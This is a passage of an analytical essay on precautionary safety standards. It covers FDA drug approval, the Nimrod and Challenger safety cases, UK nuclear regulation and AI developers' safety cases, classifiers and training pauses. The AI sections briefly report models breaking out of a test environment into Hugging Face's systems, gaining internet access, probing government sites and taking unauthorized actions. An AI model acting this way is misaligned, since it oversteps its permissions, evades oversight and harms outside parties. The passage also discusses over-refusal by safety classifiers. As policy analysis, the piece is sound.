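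Even if haste caused the whole gap, it would account for about nine more drugs with serious safety problems over 13 years. Most drugs with a black box warning stay on sale because they still help some patients. These harms must be weighed against the gains from faster access that Philipson and colleagues estimated. Deadlines can also correct a problem that Henry and Ottaviani identified, which is that examiners wait too long when delay doesn't hurt them. But in June 2025, the FDA announced vouchers promising selected companies a review within one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve, and we can infer little from ten-month deadlines about whether so short a review is safe.

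### One trial as the default

In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would normally require one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence. Makary was the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its center for vaccines and other biological products. They argued that two trials made sense when companies tested substances without knowing how they worked, but that laboratory findings and biological measurements now also show whether a drug is effective. They also argued that a second trial does not help if both use a poor comparison treatment or a doubtful measure of success, and that reviewers could examine one trial more closely. They estimated that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million.

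Prasad and Makary denied that they were relaxing standards but expected a "surge in drug development". By the deterrence argument, that surge could include ineffective drugs that a stricter standard would have kept out of trials. If a trial costs $30 million and passes 2.5 percent of ineffective drugs, testing a drug known to be useless is profitable on average once approval is worth more than $1.2 billion. If the company needs two successes and runs the second trial only after the first succeeds, approval has to be worth about $49 billion. The requirement for confirmatory evidence would deter some of these gambles, depending on how strong that evidence has to be.

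FDA's nonbinding June draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), is stricter than the article had suggested. Under the draft, a company with one trial generally needs either strong confirmatory evidence or a "highly persuasive" trial. Strong confirmatory evidence would usually come from other controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. A highly persuasive trial should, among other things, measure something that matters to patients, have consistent results and lose track of few participants. With such a trial, early research on the drug may be enough confirmation.

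The draft also lets the FDA move the cut-off in both directions. The agency may demand a significance level stricter than 2.5 percent when there is little prior reason to expect a drug to work. For severe or rare diseases, it may accept a looser one after weighing the consequences of both errors, which Montazerhodjat and Lo tried to quantify. The FDA also prefers direct measures of patients' health to surrogates where feasible, which could signal a broader shift in its approach to accelerated approval, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The stricter provisions suggest that the agency is not simply giving way to companies.

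The way the policy came about is less reassuring. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) reports that Richard Pazdur, who had led the agency's drug center, said he left partly because of the policy and the way it became public. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked what data supported it and whether anyone had been consulted. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the factors in the article reasonable and noted that over half of approvals already relied on one trial plus supporting evidence.

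Some doctors want to keep the two-trial rule for particular diseases. *From Signal to Certainty*, a 2026 article on the lung disease COPD, accepts a single trial only if it has a large, precisely measured effect and a low risk of bias. COPD varies greatly between patients, and the major trials exclude more than half of them. A second trial with the same exclusions would leave out the same kinds of patients, so the argument supports a second trial with different exclusions more than a repeat of the first.

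### Using earlier evidence to pass a trial

In January 2026, the FDA also published draft guidance on Bayesian methods. In a Bayesian analysis, researchers start with a prior, which summarizes earlier evidence about a drug's effect, and update it with the trial's results. If the prior contains substantial information, the agency no longer insists that a company limit the chance that an ineffective drug passes, a change Gelman and colleagues call "a major break from the past".

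Suppose a new trial finds an effect 1.5 standard errors above zero, short of the usual cut-off of 1.96. If an earlier trial of the same size found the same effect and serves as the prior, the combined result is 2.12 standard errors above zero, and the drug passes. But with this prior, a drug that does nothing would pass about 10 percent of the time instead of 2.5 percent, and it would pass 39 percent of the time if the prior put the effect at 2.5 standard errors.

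Gelman and colleagues reply that good earlier evidence already makes it unlikely that the drug does nothing, so the error rate for ineffective drugs is a poor guide. That is right if the prior fairly reflects that evidence, but a company with several earlier trials could game the test by basing its prior on only the best one. Gelman and colleagues therefore want companies to state the prior clearly and show reviewers how much it affects the result. Evans, Fleming and colleagues are more worried that such methods "can compromise evidentiary and integrity standards". Discussing this concern in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, Gelman agrees that a bad prior can produce a bad result but points out that any statistical method can be misused.

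### Telling correction from pressure

The timing of a change can help distinguish a correction from a concession to pressure. A regulator correcting a mistake can announce a general rule before it sees the results, while pressure is more likely to work on a single application after the drug has failed. By this measure, the 1997 law and the June 2026 draft look like corrections, and the approval of aducanumab does not. A decision in February 2026 is harder to classify. According to Gelman and colleagues, the head of the center for biological products refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because the company had not compared it with high-dose vaccines in older adults. The agency reversed the decision after a week. New trial data cannot explain so quick a reversal, but the agency may have been correcting a mistaken refusal.

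The FDA's motives are harder to establish. *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*, a 2026 article, traces the new guidance to scientific criticism of older methods, but concedes that the internal memoranda are not public and that industry advocacy may have played a part. Ramachandran (2025) told the Senate in written testimony that the FDA had "increasingly relaxed regulatory standards for approval", which is true whether the cause was scientific criticism or industry advocacy.

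The FDA could get the best evidence by choosing a random sample of the drugs it approved on one trial and having independent researchers run a second trial of each. The looser standard would be working as intended if the share that failed roughly matched what the agency had said it would tolerate for each disease. Existing safety records are a poor substitute. Earlier studies cited by Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA took safety action more often on drugs with accelerated approval or priority review, but these drugs tend to treat sicker patients, for whom greater risks can be worth taking.

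Defenders of early approval have long promised better follow-up in return, but the record is mixed. A 2022 law strengthened the rules for accelerated approval, including by requiring that confirmatory studies be under way. Prasad and Makary tied the one-trial default to a new effort to collect data on drugs in use, although Califf noted that their article gave no details. Companies have also been slow to publish trial results. Narayan and colleagues found that results took well over a year on average to appear in the public trial registry, past the legal limit. The FDA can fine companies up to $10,000 a day for late reporting, but by 2021 it had sent only four notices and collected no fines.

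## What accident inquiries and reviews found about safety cases

In Britain, operators of systems such as nuclear plants and military aircraft usually have to argue in a safety case that the systems are safe. A drug company can run a trial that a useless drug will probably fail, but these operators can't test for a meltdown or fly hundreds of aircraft until some catch fire. Most of what outsiders know about how well safety cases work comes from inquiries, usually ordered after an accident and occasionally after years of delay.

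### An argument in place of a trial

A safety case has to show that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. It usually has three layers: claim, argument and evidence. For an aircraft, one claim might be that no fire will start in a particular compartment. The argument might be that a fire needs both fuel and heat, and that the two never meet there. The evidence would be leak records and pipe temperatures. If the records are missing, the operator has failed to show that the aircraft is safe, and in principle that is enough for the regulator to ground it without showing that it is dangerous.

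British law also requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court decision, an operator must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, has treated "grossly" as a factor of between 2 and 10, with higher factors for greater risks.

Suppose a precaution would prevent an average of 0.1 deaths over a plant's lifetime, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify spending £200,000. If the regulator multiplies that limit by 10, the operator must spend up to £2 million. A plant whose operator refuses to pay £1.5 million therefore fails, although the precaution costs more than seven times its estimated benefit. This form of rejection bias is unusually open, because the factor is a number that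 people can argue about. But the requirement has no fixed end point. A precaution that cost too much ten years ago may be affordable now, so the operator may have to keep adding more.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before the fire. BAE Systems, the aerospace company that supported the aircraft, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defense technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to extracts on a Business & Human Rights Resource Centre page.

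The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became mostly paperwork. BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", according to a summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave also found that BAE's representatives had not told the ministry how much remained unfinished.

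The authors wrongly assessed some of the hazards that they did assess. An RAF board of inquiry had already found two mistakes in the entry for the compartment where the fire probably began. The authors rated a fuel leak as "Improbable", a category for events that happen to one or two aircraft in the life of a fleet, but the Nimrods had about 40 fuel leaks a year. They also assumed that a pipe in the compartment carried hot air only while the engines were starting, although crews used it in flight too.

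The ministry treated open hazards as unfinished paperwork, and the aircraft kept flying. If the burden of proof had rested on the operator, an open hazard would have been a reason to stop or restrict flying until someone closed it. The ministry was reinterpreting the rules, since nobody had changed them to allow this. BAE also gamed the test by concealing how many hazards were still open.

The ministry could have caught this but accepted the case with little challenge. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports Haddon-Cave's complaint that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, his speech published by the judiciary of England and Wales, also mentions budget cuts and a major reorganization at the ministry in the preceding years. Both probably made careful review less likely. But for the most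 part, the officials didn't know there was a choice to make, and the inquiry did not find that they had weighed the loss of a grounded fleet against the danger and chosen to fly.

Haddon-Cave found the same faults in "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The documents were long and obscure, gave too little attention to the major hazards, and were often written by consultants who might never have visited the aircraft. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the system had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He had recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would start by looking for danger instead of defending a conclusion.

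### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each joint between the booster's steel segments had two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. The joints were originally designed so that hot gas would never touch either ring.

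The presidential inquiry, known as the Rogers Commission, traced how that requirement disappeared. These steps come from the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*:

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, the joint opened slightly instead of closing | Thiokol saw no significant problem and planned no further tests of it |
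| November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches into a first ring | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Relabeled the joint as having no backup, then waived the rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Gas damaged first rings in two joints on one flight | Accepted "some" damage on later flights |
| January 1985 | Gas got past a first ring on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called this "not desirable but … acceptable" |
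| April 1985 | A first ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each flight |

Managers had a technical argument for accepting the damage. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. When a ring then lost 0.171 inches, the calculation was shown to be wrong for at least some conditions. That ring was in a nozzle joint, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, thought it had been faulty from the start and that the leak test before launch had been too weak to reveal the bad seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, replied that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it should at least be suspect for the joints between segments.

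The leak test is a rare case in which a stricter test made a product more dangerous. Technicians forced air into the space between the two rings to check for leaks, but the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas could also hold the air in and hide a bad seal. Marshall and Thiokol therefore raised the pressure. The higher pressure exposed bad seals but also blew holes in the putty, through which jets of hot gas could reach the rings. The share of flights with nozzle joint problems rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after the first increase and 88 percent after the second. NASA had switched to a different putty shortly before the first increase, so the pressure may not explain the whole rise. But witnesses from Marshall and Thiokol knew that it contributed, and they kept the stronger test because it ensured that each joint passed.

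A launch constraint was supposed to stop flights until engineers had fixed a problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy imposed one in July 1985 and had the authority to waive it himself. He waived it for seven flights in a row, ending with Challenger's. NASA's more senior managers apparently never learned of the constraint.

The Rogers Commission had mostly blamed managers who failed to act on warnings or pass them on. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the engineers and managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, in which waivers were routine. Each time an O-ring came back damaged, they analyzed the damage, decided it was tolerable and came to expect it on later flights. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

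Evidence supports both accounts. According to a 1978 Marshall memo, fixing the seal was "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure", so Marshall knew of the danger early. But Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who fought hardest against the last launch, wrote in July 1985 that the accepted position had been "to fly without fear of failure". If Vaughan is right, an auditor checking whether NASA followed its own rules would have found little wrong.

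### The night before the launch

Challenger's launch was forecast to be far colder than any earlier one. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Managers at NASA's Marshall center challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's executives then overruled their own engineers. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the center, likewise reports that managers at both organizations rejected calls for a delay.

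The engineers' evidence was good but incomplete. In a test the previous year, a compressed O-ring kept contact with a moving metal surface at 100°F and lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F, it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. But the flight history they presented did not seem to show that cold mattered, because gas had got past O-rings on a launch at 75°F as well as on the one at 53°F. Including the flights without damage would have changed that impression. The commission pointed out that all four flights at 63°F or below had heat damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

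Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of the usual rule. Nobody could show whether the joint would fail or hold at about 31°F, its estimated temperature at launch. Under the usual rule, that uncertainty would have delayed the launch. Reversing the burden of proof was enough to change the decision, even if the cut-off for each kind of evidence stayed the same.

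A false rejection here would have delayed the launch until the weather warmed, though NASA had already postponed this flight several times. Most criteria that favor rejection involve a worse trade-off.

### Hindsight and the cases nobody examined

Before Challenger's last flight, 24 shuttle missions had returned safely, and managers took this as evidence that the joints worked. But even if each launch had a 4 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 38 percent. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman suggests in *Warning, or False Alarm* (2015) that people who already know an activity is dangerous see a near miss as a warning, while others see it as a sign that the risk is low. In Heimann's model, agencies make the same mistake when they remove checks after a long safe period.

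Investigators know which joint failed, so the memos about that joint look like obvious warnings. The shuttle had hundreds of other parts whose failure could destroy it, and engineers presumably worried about many of them. To judge how much attention the 1978 memo deserved, we would need to know how many similarly worded memos were about parts that never failed. If there were dozens, halting flights for each one might have grounded the shuttle permanently.

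The Nimrod inquiry has a similar gap. If half of all military safety cases had the faults Haddon-Cave described, an investigator would have a 50 percent chance of finding them after any crash, even if they had nothing to do with its cause. Haddon-Cave had stronger evidence than that, because the hazard the safety case neglected was apparently the one that destroyed the aircraft. But nobody orders an inquiry when a safety case leads an operator to move a pipe and no fire follows, so inquiries provide little evidence of how often bad safety cases lead to accidents or good ones prevent them.

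Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) argue in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that researchers should study ordinary safety work instead of accidents. To study safety cases this way, researchers could have engineers review a random sample without knowing which systems later had trouble. Accidents are rare, so the researchers would probably have to count hazards that emerged later instead.

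### A review that found too much caution

In 2025, the British government asked John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the country's competition regulator, to review nuclear regulation. His taskforce examined both civil and military nuclear work and reached almost the opposite conclusion from Haddon-Cave's. Its interim report described "a culture of risk aversion irrespective of cost" (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025). According to World Nuclear News' *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce*, the final report called Britain the most expensive country in the world for nuclear projects and described regulation as "central" to its relative decline.

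The taskforce also described regulation as a "one-way ratchet", a phrase that the Nuclear Industry Association's *A challenge to the whole industry* repeated with approval. The legal standard makes this plausible, because an operator that leaves out a precaution has to argue that its cost is grossly disproportionate, which takes time and may fail. Adding the precaution avoids that argument, and the operator may be able to pass the cost on to customers or taxpayers. Once one plant has the precaution, the owner of the next will find it harder to call the precaution unreasonable.

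The best-known figure in the final report is the cost of protecting fish at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant under construction in southwest England. The taskforce put it at about £700 million, for an estimated saving of less than one salmon a year on average, along with several hundred fish of other protected species. Wildlife groups objected that the estimate left out much larger numbers of unprotected fish. They also pointed out that the most disputed measure, an underwater loudspeaker system, accounted for only about £50 million of the total. The money went on meeting environmental rules, so the figure is weak evidence on whether nuclear safety cases are too strict.

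The evidence on safety rules is harder to interpret. EDF, the French company building Hinkley Point C, said in 2024 that adapting its reactor to British rules had required 7,000 design changes, 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete. But EDF was explaining why the plant was late and over budget, so it had good reason to blame someone else. Its reactor of the same general type at Flamanville, built under the French regulator, cost about four times its original budget and started 12 years late. British rules may have made Hinkley Point C more expensive, but they can't explain the overrun in France.

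In his letter to the prime minister in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) says the government asked for radical reforms that would improve delivery "without compromising safety". That may be possible when several regulators review the same question. If they all rely on the same documents, removing a duplicate review saves months and lets through hardly any more bad designs. It is less plausible for a reform that lowers what operators must spend on reducing risk, because some of the precautions they then leave out would probably have been necessary.

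The government accepted all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, starting with a single lead regulator for nuclear projects, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. Fingleton's work has its own selection problem, because he had to explain why construction was slow, whereas Haddon-Cave had to explain 14 deaths, and each found the kind of error his inquiry had been set up to find. Both could be right, since a long safety case can be expensive for the operator and still miss the main hazard.

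### Safety work that cannot bring bad news

In their 2017 paper *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander described how people can put effort into safety without gaining protection. They call a safety activity "probatively blind" when it makes people more confident than the information gained can justify. The people doing the work may be sincere and follow every step, but they would have reached the same reassuring result if the system had been dangerous.

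In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 systems are safe. If reviewers approve the safety cases of 95 percent of the safe systems and 90 percent of the unsafe ones, they approve 76 safe systems and 18 unsafe ones, so approval raises the chance that a system is safe only from 80 percent to 81 percent. If they approved only 20 percent of the unsafe ones, approval would raise that chance to 95 percent. The work and the file might look much the same in both situations, and the file's readers might be about as confident.

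A requirement that looks strongly biased toward rejection can therefore reject hardly any systems, while the operator still pays for the safety case and loses time writing it. Requiring more signatures may not help. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), Rae and Alexander note that experts, combined judgments and formal methods of gathering opinions all increase confidence in a safety analysis, but they question whether that confidence is justified.

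Reiman and Rollenhagen, writing about assumptions in safety management, recommend that organizations continually counter people's tendency to look for confirmation. One check is to plant errors in a draft safety case and see whether reviewers find them. Another is to ask, before the review begins, what result would make the organization stop. Thiokol and Marshall seem to have kept changing their answer to that question as the damage got worse.

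### Safety cases for AI models

AI developers have borrowed safety cases from these older industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why each model is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic now prefers risk reports, which are closer to what Haddon-Cave wanted.

OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, said that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity appear at each level of capability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*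 reported that the company had introduced safety cases.

Several of the guidelines address faults like those in the Nimrod case. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team writes a dissent report on weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Monitoring should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehavior, which usually means accepting more false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. This last rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as the shuttle's rules were supposed to do.

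However, the dissenter and the leaders all work for the company and depend on much the same evidence. Giving three people a veto means that all three must approve, but their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. OpenAI also wants internal overseers and auditors to have enough access to check the argument, which would help if the auditors could publish what they found. A count of vetoes would be informative but ambiguous, because zero vetoes could mean that the reviewers approve everything or that the training teams fix problems before the review.

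AI safety cases could also fail because nobody knows what a sound one would contain. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system, then specify the conditions in which it will operate, usually assuming that people will use it as intended. Long argues that for highly capable AI, even these steps run into unsolved scientific questions. The steps are harder for a general-purpose model than for a patrol aircraft with a flight manual, because people use the model for almost anything and deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers.

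Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a rule under which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Since there is no accepted method for showing that a dangerously capable model is safe, he expects auditors to rely on loose judgments while companies press them to approve. Dangerous models would then go ahead "with a stamp of approval". He also thinks the rule would give companies a reason to avoid tests in which a model might behave badly, which would leave everyone knowing less about the model.

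But Westover also warns that the same rule could pause development for too long, delaying benefits and letting an adversary get ahead. Both objections can hold, because auditors with no reliable way to tell good arguments from bad can make both kinds of mistake. Which kind is more common may depend mostly on who is pressuring them. As a stopgap, Westover suggests rules that don't require judging a particular model, such as a ban on using any model for AI research until it is six months old. A company could not argue its way around such a ban, but the ban would delay safe models for as long as dangerous ones.

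## What precautionary triggers have cost AI developers

AI developers have restricted, delayed and paused work on models that nobody had shown to be dangerous. The best-documented case dates from May 2025, when Anthropic put its strongest safeguards yet on a new Claude model without having established that the model needed them.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All the company's earlier models had run under ASL-2. ASL-3 was meant for models that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy required ASL-3 if a model reached that threshold or if Anthropic's testing had not yet established that the model was far enough below it.

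Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, but it could not say the same of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, such as acquiring a virus, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. These results did not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 at the same time, so the criterion did not trigger ASL-3 protections for every new model.

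The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. They were aimed mainly at "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defenses. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find such jailbreaks and monitored past conversations for signs of misuse. To prevent theft of the model, it used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems.

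Anthropic said it acted early because it wanted the safeguards ready before a model definitely needed them, and because it expected the first version to have faults that only use would reveal. If the next model was going to need ASL-3 anyway, a false rejection of Opus 4 meant paying for the safeguards some months too soon. That is a much smaller loss than the false rejection of a good drug, which patients may never get.

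The company said it might remove the safeguards if further testing cleared Opus 4. In February 2026 it was still improving them.

### The grey zone and the laboratory trial

By then, Anthropic had concluded that the problem went beyond one model. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the results weren't convincing evidence that the risk was high either, because answering questions about viruses is different from growing one.

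Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and called the results ambiguous. The description fits a randomized trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported that month in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. All the participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

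The main outcome was the number of participants who completed three tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus (one not known to cause disease). Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

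Other results leaned toward a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a model they had not planned in advance and estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62).

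The trial was too small for such a difficult project. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, raising that chance to 80 percent would take around 630 participants, four times as many as the trial had.

Even a larger trial would have left open how much help is too much, because Anthropic's threshold doesn't include a number. The pooled estimate is evidence against these models having crossed the threshold if "significantly assist" means tripling a novice's chances, but the trial is inconclusive if it means raising them by half.

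The estimate could also be too low or too high. Two fifths of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyze, so more practiced users might have gained more. But the organizers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which someone planning an attack would have to set up alone. The work ended in August 2025, six months before publication. Anthropic complained that developers have more powerful models by the time such studies finish, so the results apply to a model that matters less.

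Even so, this study is about the closest anyone has come to checking the ASL-3 decision. Participants could use Opus 4 with its classifiers off, among other models, and most were undergraduates, much like the people the threshold describes. Removing safeguards to see what happens would be reckless in public, but researchers can do it in a laboratory with a harmless virus.

### What the classifiers cost users

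A classifier that blocks a harmless request makes a false rejection on a small scale. Anthropic's report on ASL-3 called these errors "inevitable" and said they should affect only a narrow range of traffic. The report gave no rate, but Anthropic's researchers published rates separately.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described the method a few months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The first prototype resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version raised the share of ordinary conversations that ended in a refusal by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al.) reported that a newer system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. The two figures are not quite the same measure, since the first is an increase over an unguarded model, but the improvement is large, from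 about 3,800 refusals per million conversations to 500.

Nearly all of those 500 refusals are probably still mistakes. If ten conversations in a million were real attempts to get help with a weapon and the classifiers caught every one, the other 490 refusals, or 98 percent, would be false. Accepting that many false refusals can be sensible if it stops the ten real attempts.

Refusals also fall mainly on the minority of people who ask about viruses, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. If all of the refusals came from the 0.5 percent of conversations closest to the forbidden subjects, one in ten of those conversations would end in a refusal, and many of the people affected would be biologists or students. Anthropic exempts some vetted organizations it already has a relationship with. A university or drug company can presumably qualify more easily than a student working alone.

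### What monitoring costs in computing

The classifiers of early 2025 added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to answer a request. Anthropic called the overhead "moderate" when it activated ASL-3. Cunningham and colleagues described a system that screens every exchange with a lightweight check and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing. This system uses about a fortieth of the computing needed to run one large classifier on every exchange.

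Monitoring a model for its own misbehavior is a newer expense. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools.

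OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, that would leave about a sixth less computing for the work itself. The figure isn't enough to calculate the overhead for the whole company, because it covers only monitored work and varies widely by task. OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

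The monitoring also has a precautionary trigger. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. The full cost therefore includes training time lost to false alarms, but OpenAI did not say how many there were.

### Pauses and delays

The companies were more forthcoming about time. These are the main halts in training that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the second half of 2026:

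| Company | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a coming model had dangerous hacking abilities |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
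| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident; the company raised its own standard |

Only the last of these cases is purely precautionary. The others were at least partly responses to failures that had already happened, so a bias toward rejection does not account for their whole cost, but they still give some idea of what a halt involves.

During Anthropic's summer pause, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before resuming feature work. If the reassignment lasted four weeks, it took around 600 engineer-weeks. Even if the models had been harmless, only part of that time would have been lost, because the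 company got security work in place of new features.

OpenAI said that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give an amount. In August, it paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was also on hold. In September, it stopped training again and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This pause lasted less than two weeks, so the condition could apparently be met.

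A few days after that pause became public, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company was worried about unauthorized behavior. The head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Her statement gave no measure of how far short it fell.

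Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

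The six-week delay to pretraining may have a tiny effect on the wider pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project, which models AI progress, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Research continues during the six weeks, so when pretraining starts, the company can use much of what it has learned.

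Anthropic's other new measure is a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. This wait looks shorter but may matter more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland's own estimates are delays of about two weeks for AI that can fully automate AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. These forecasts assume that developers keep up the wait as AI speeds up its own development, so the delay recurs with every new AI model. They are uncertain, and all come from one model of AI progress.

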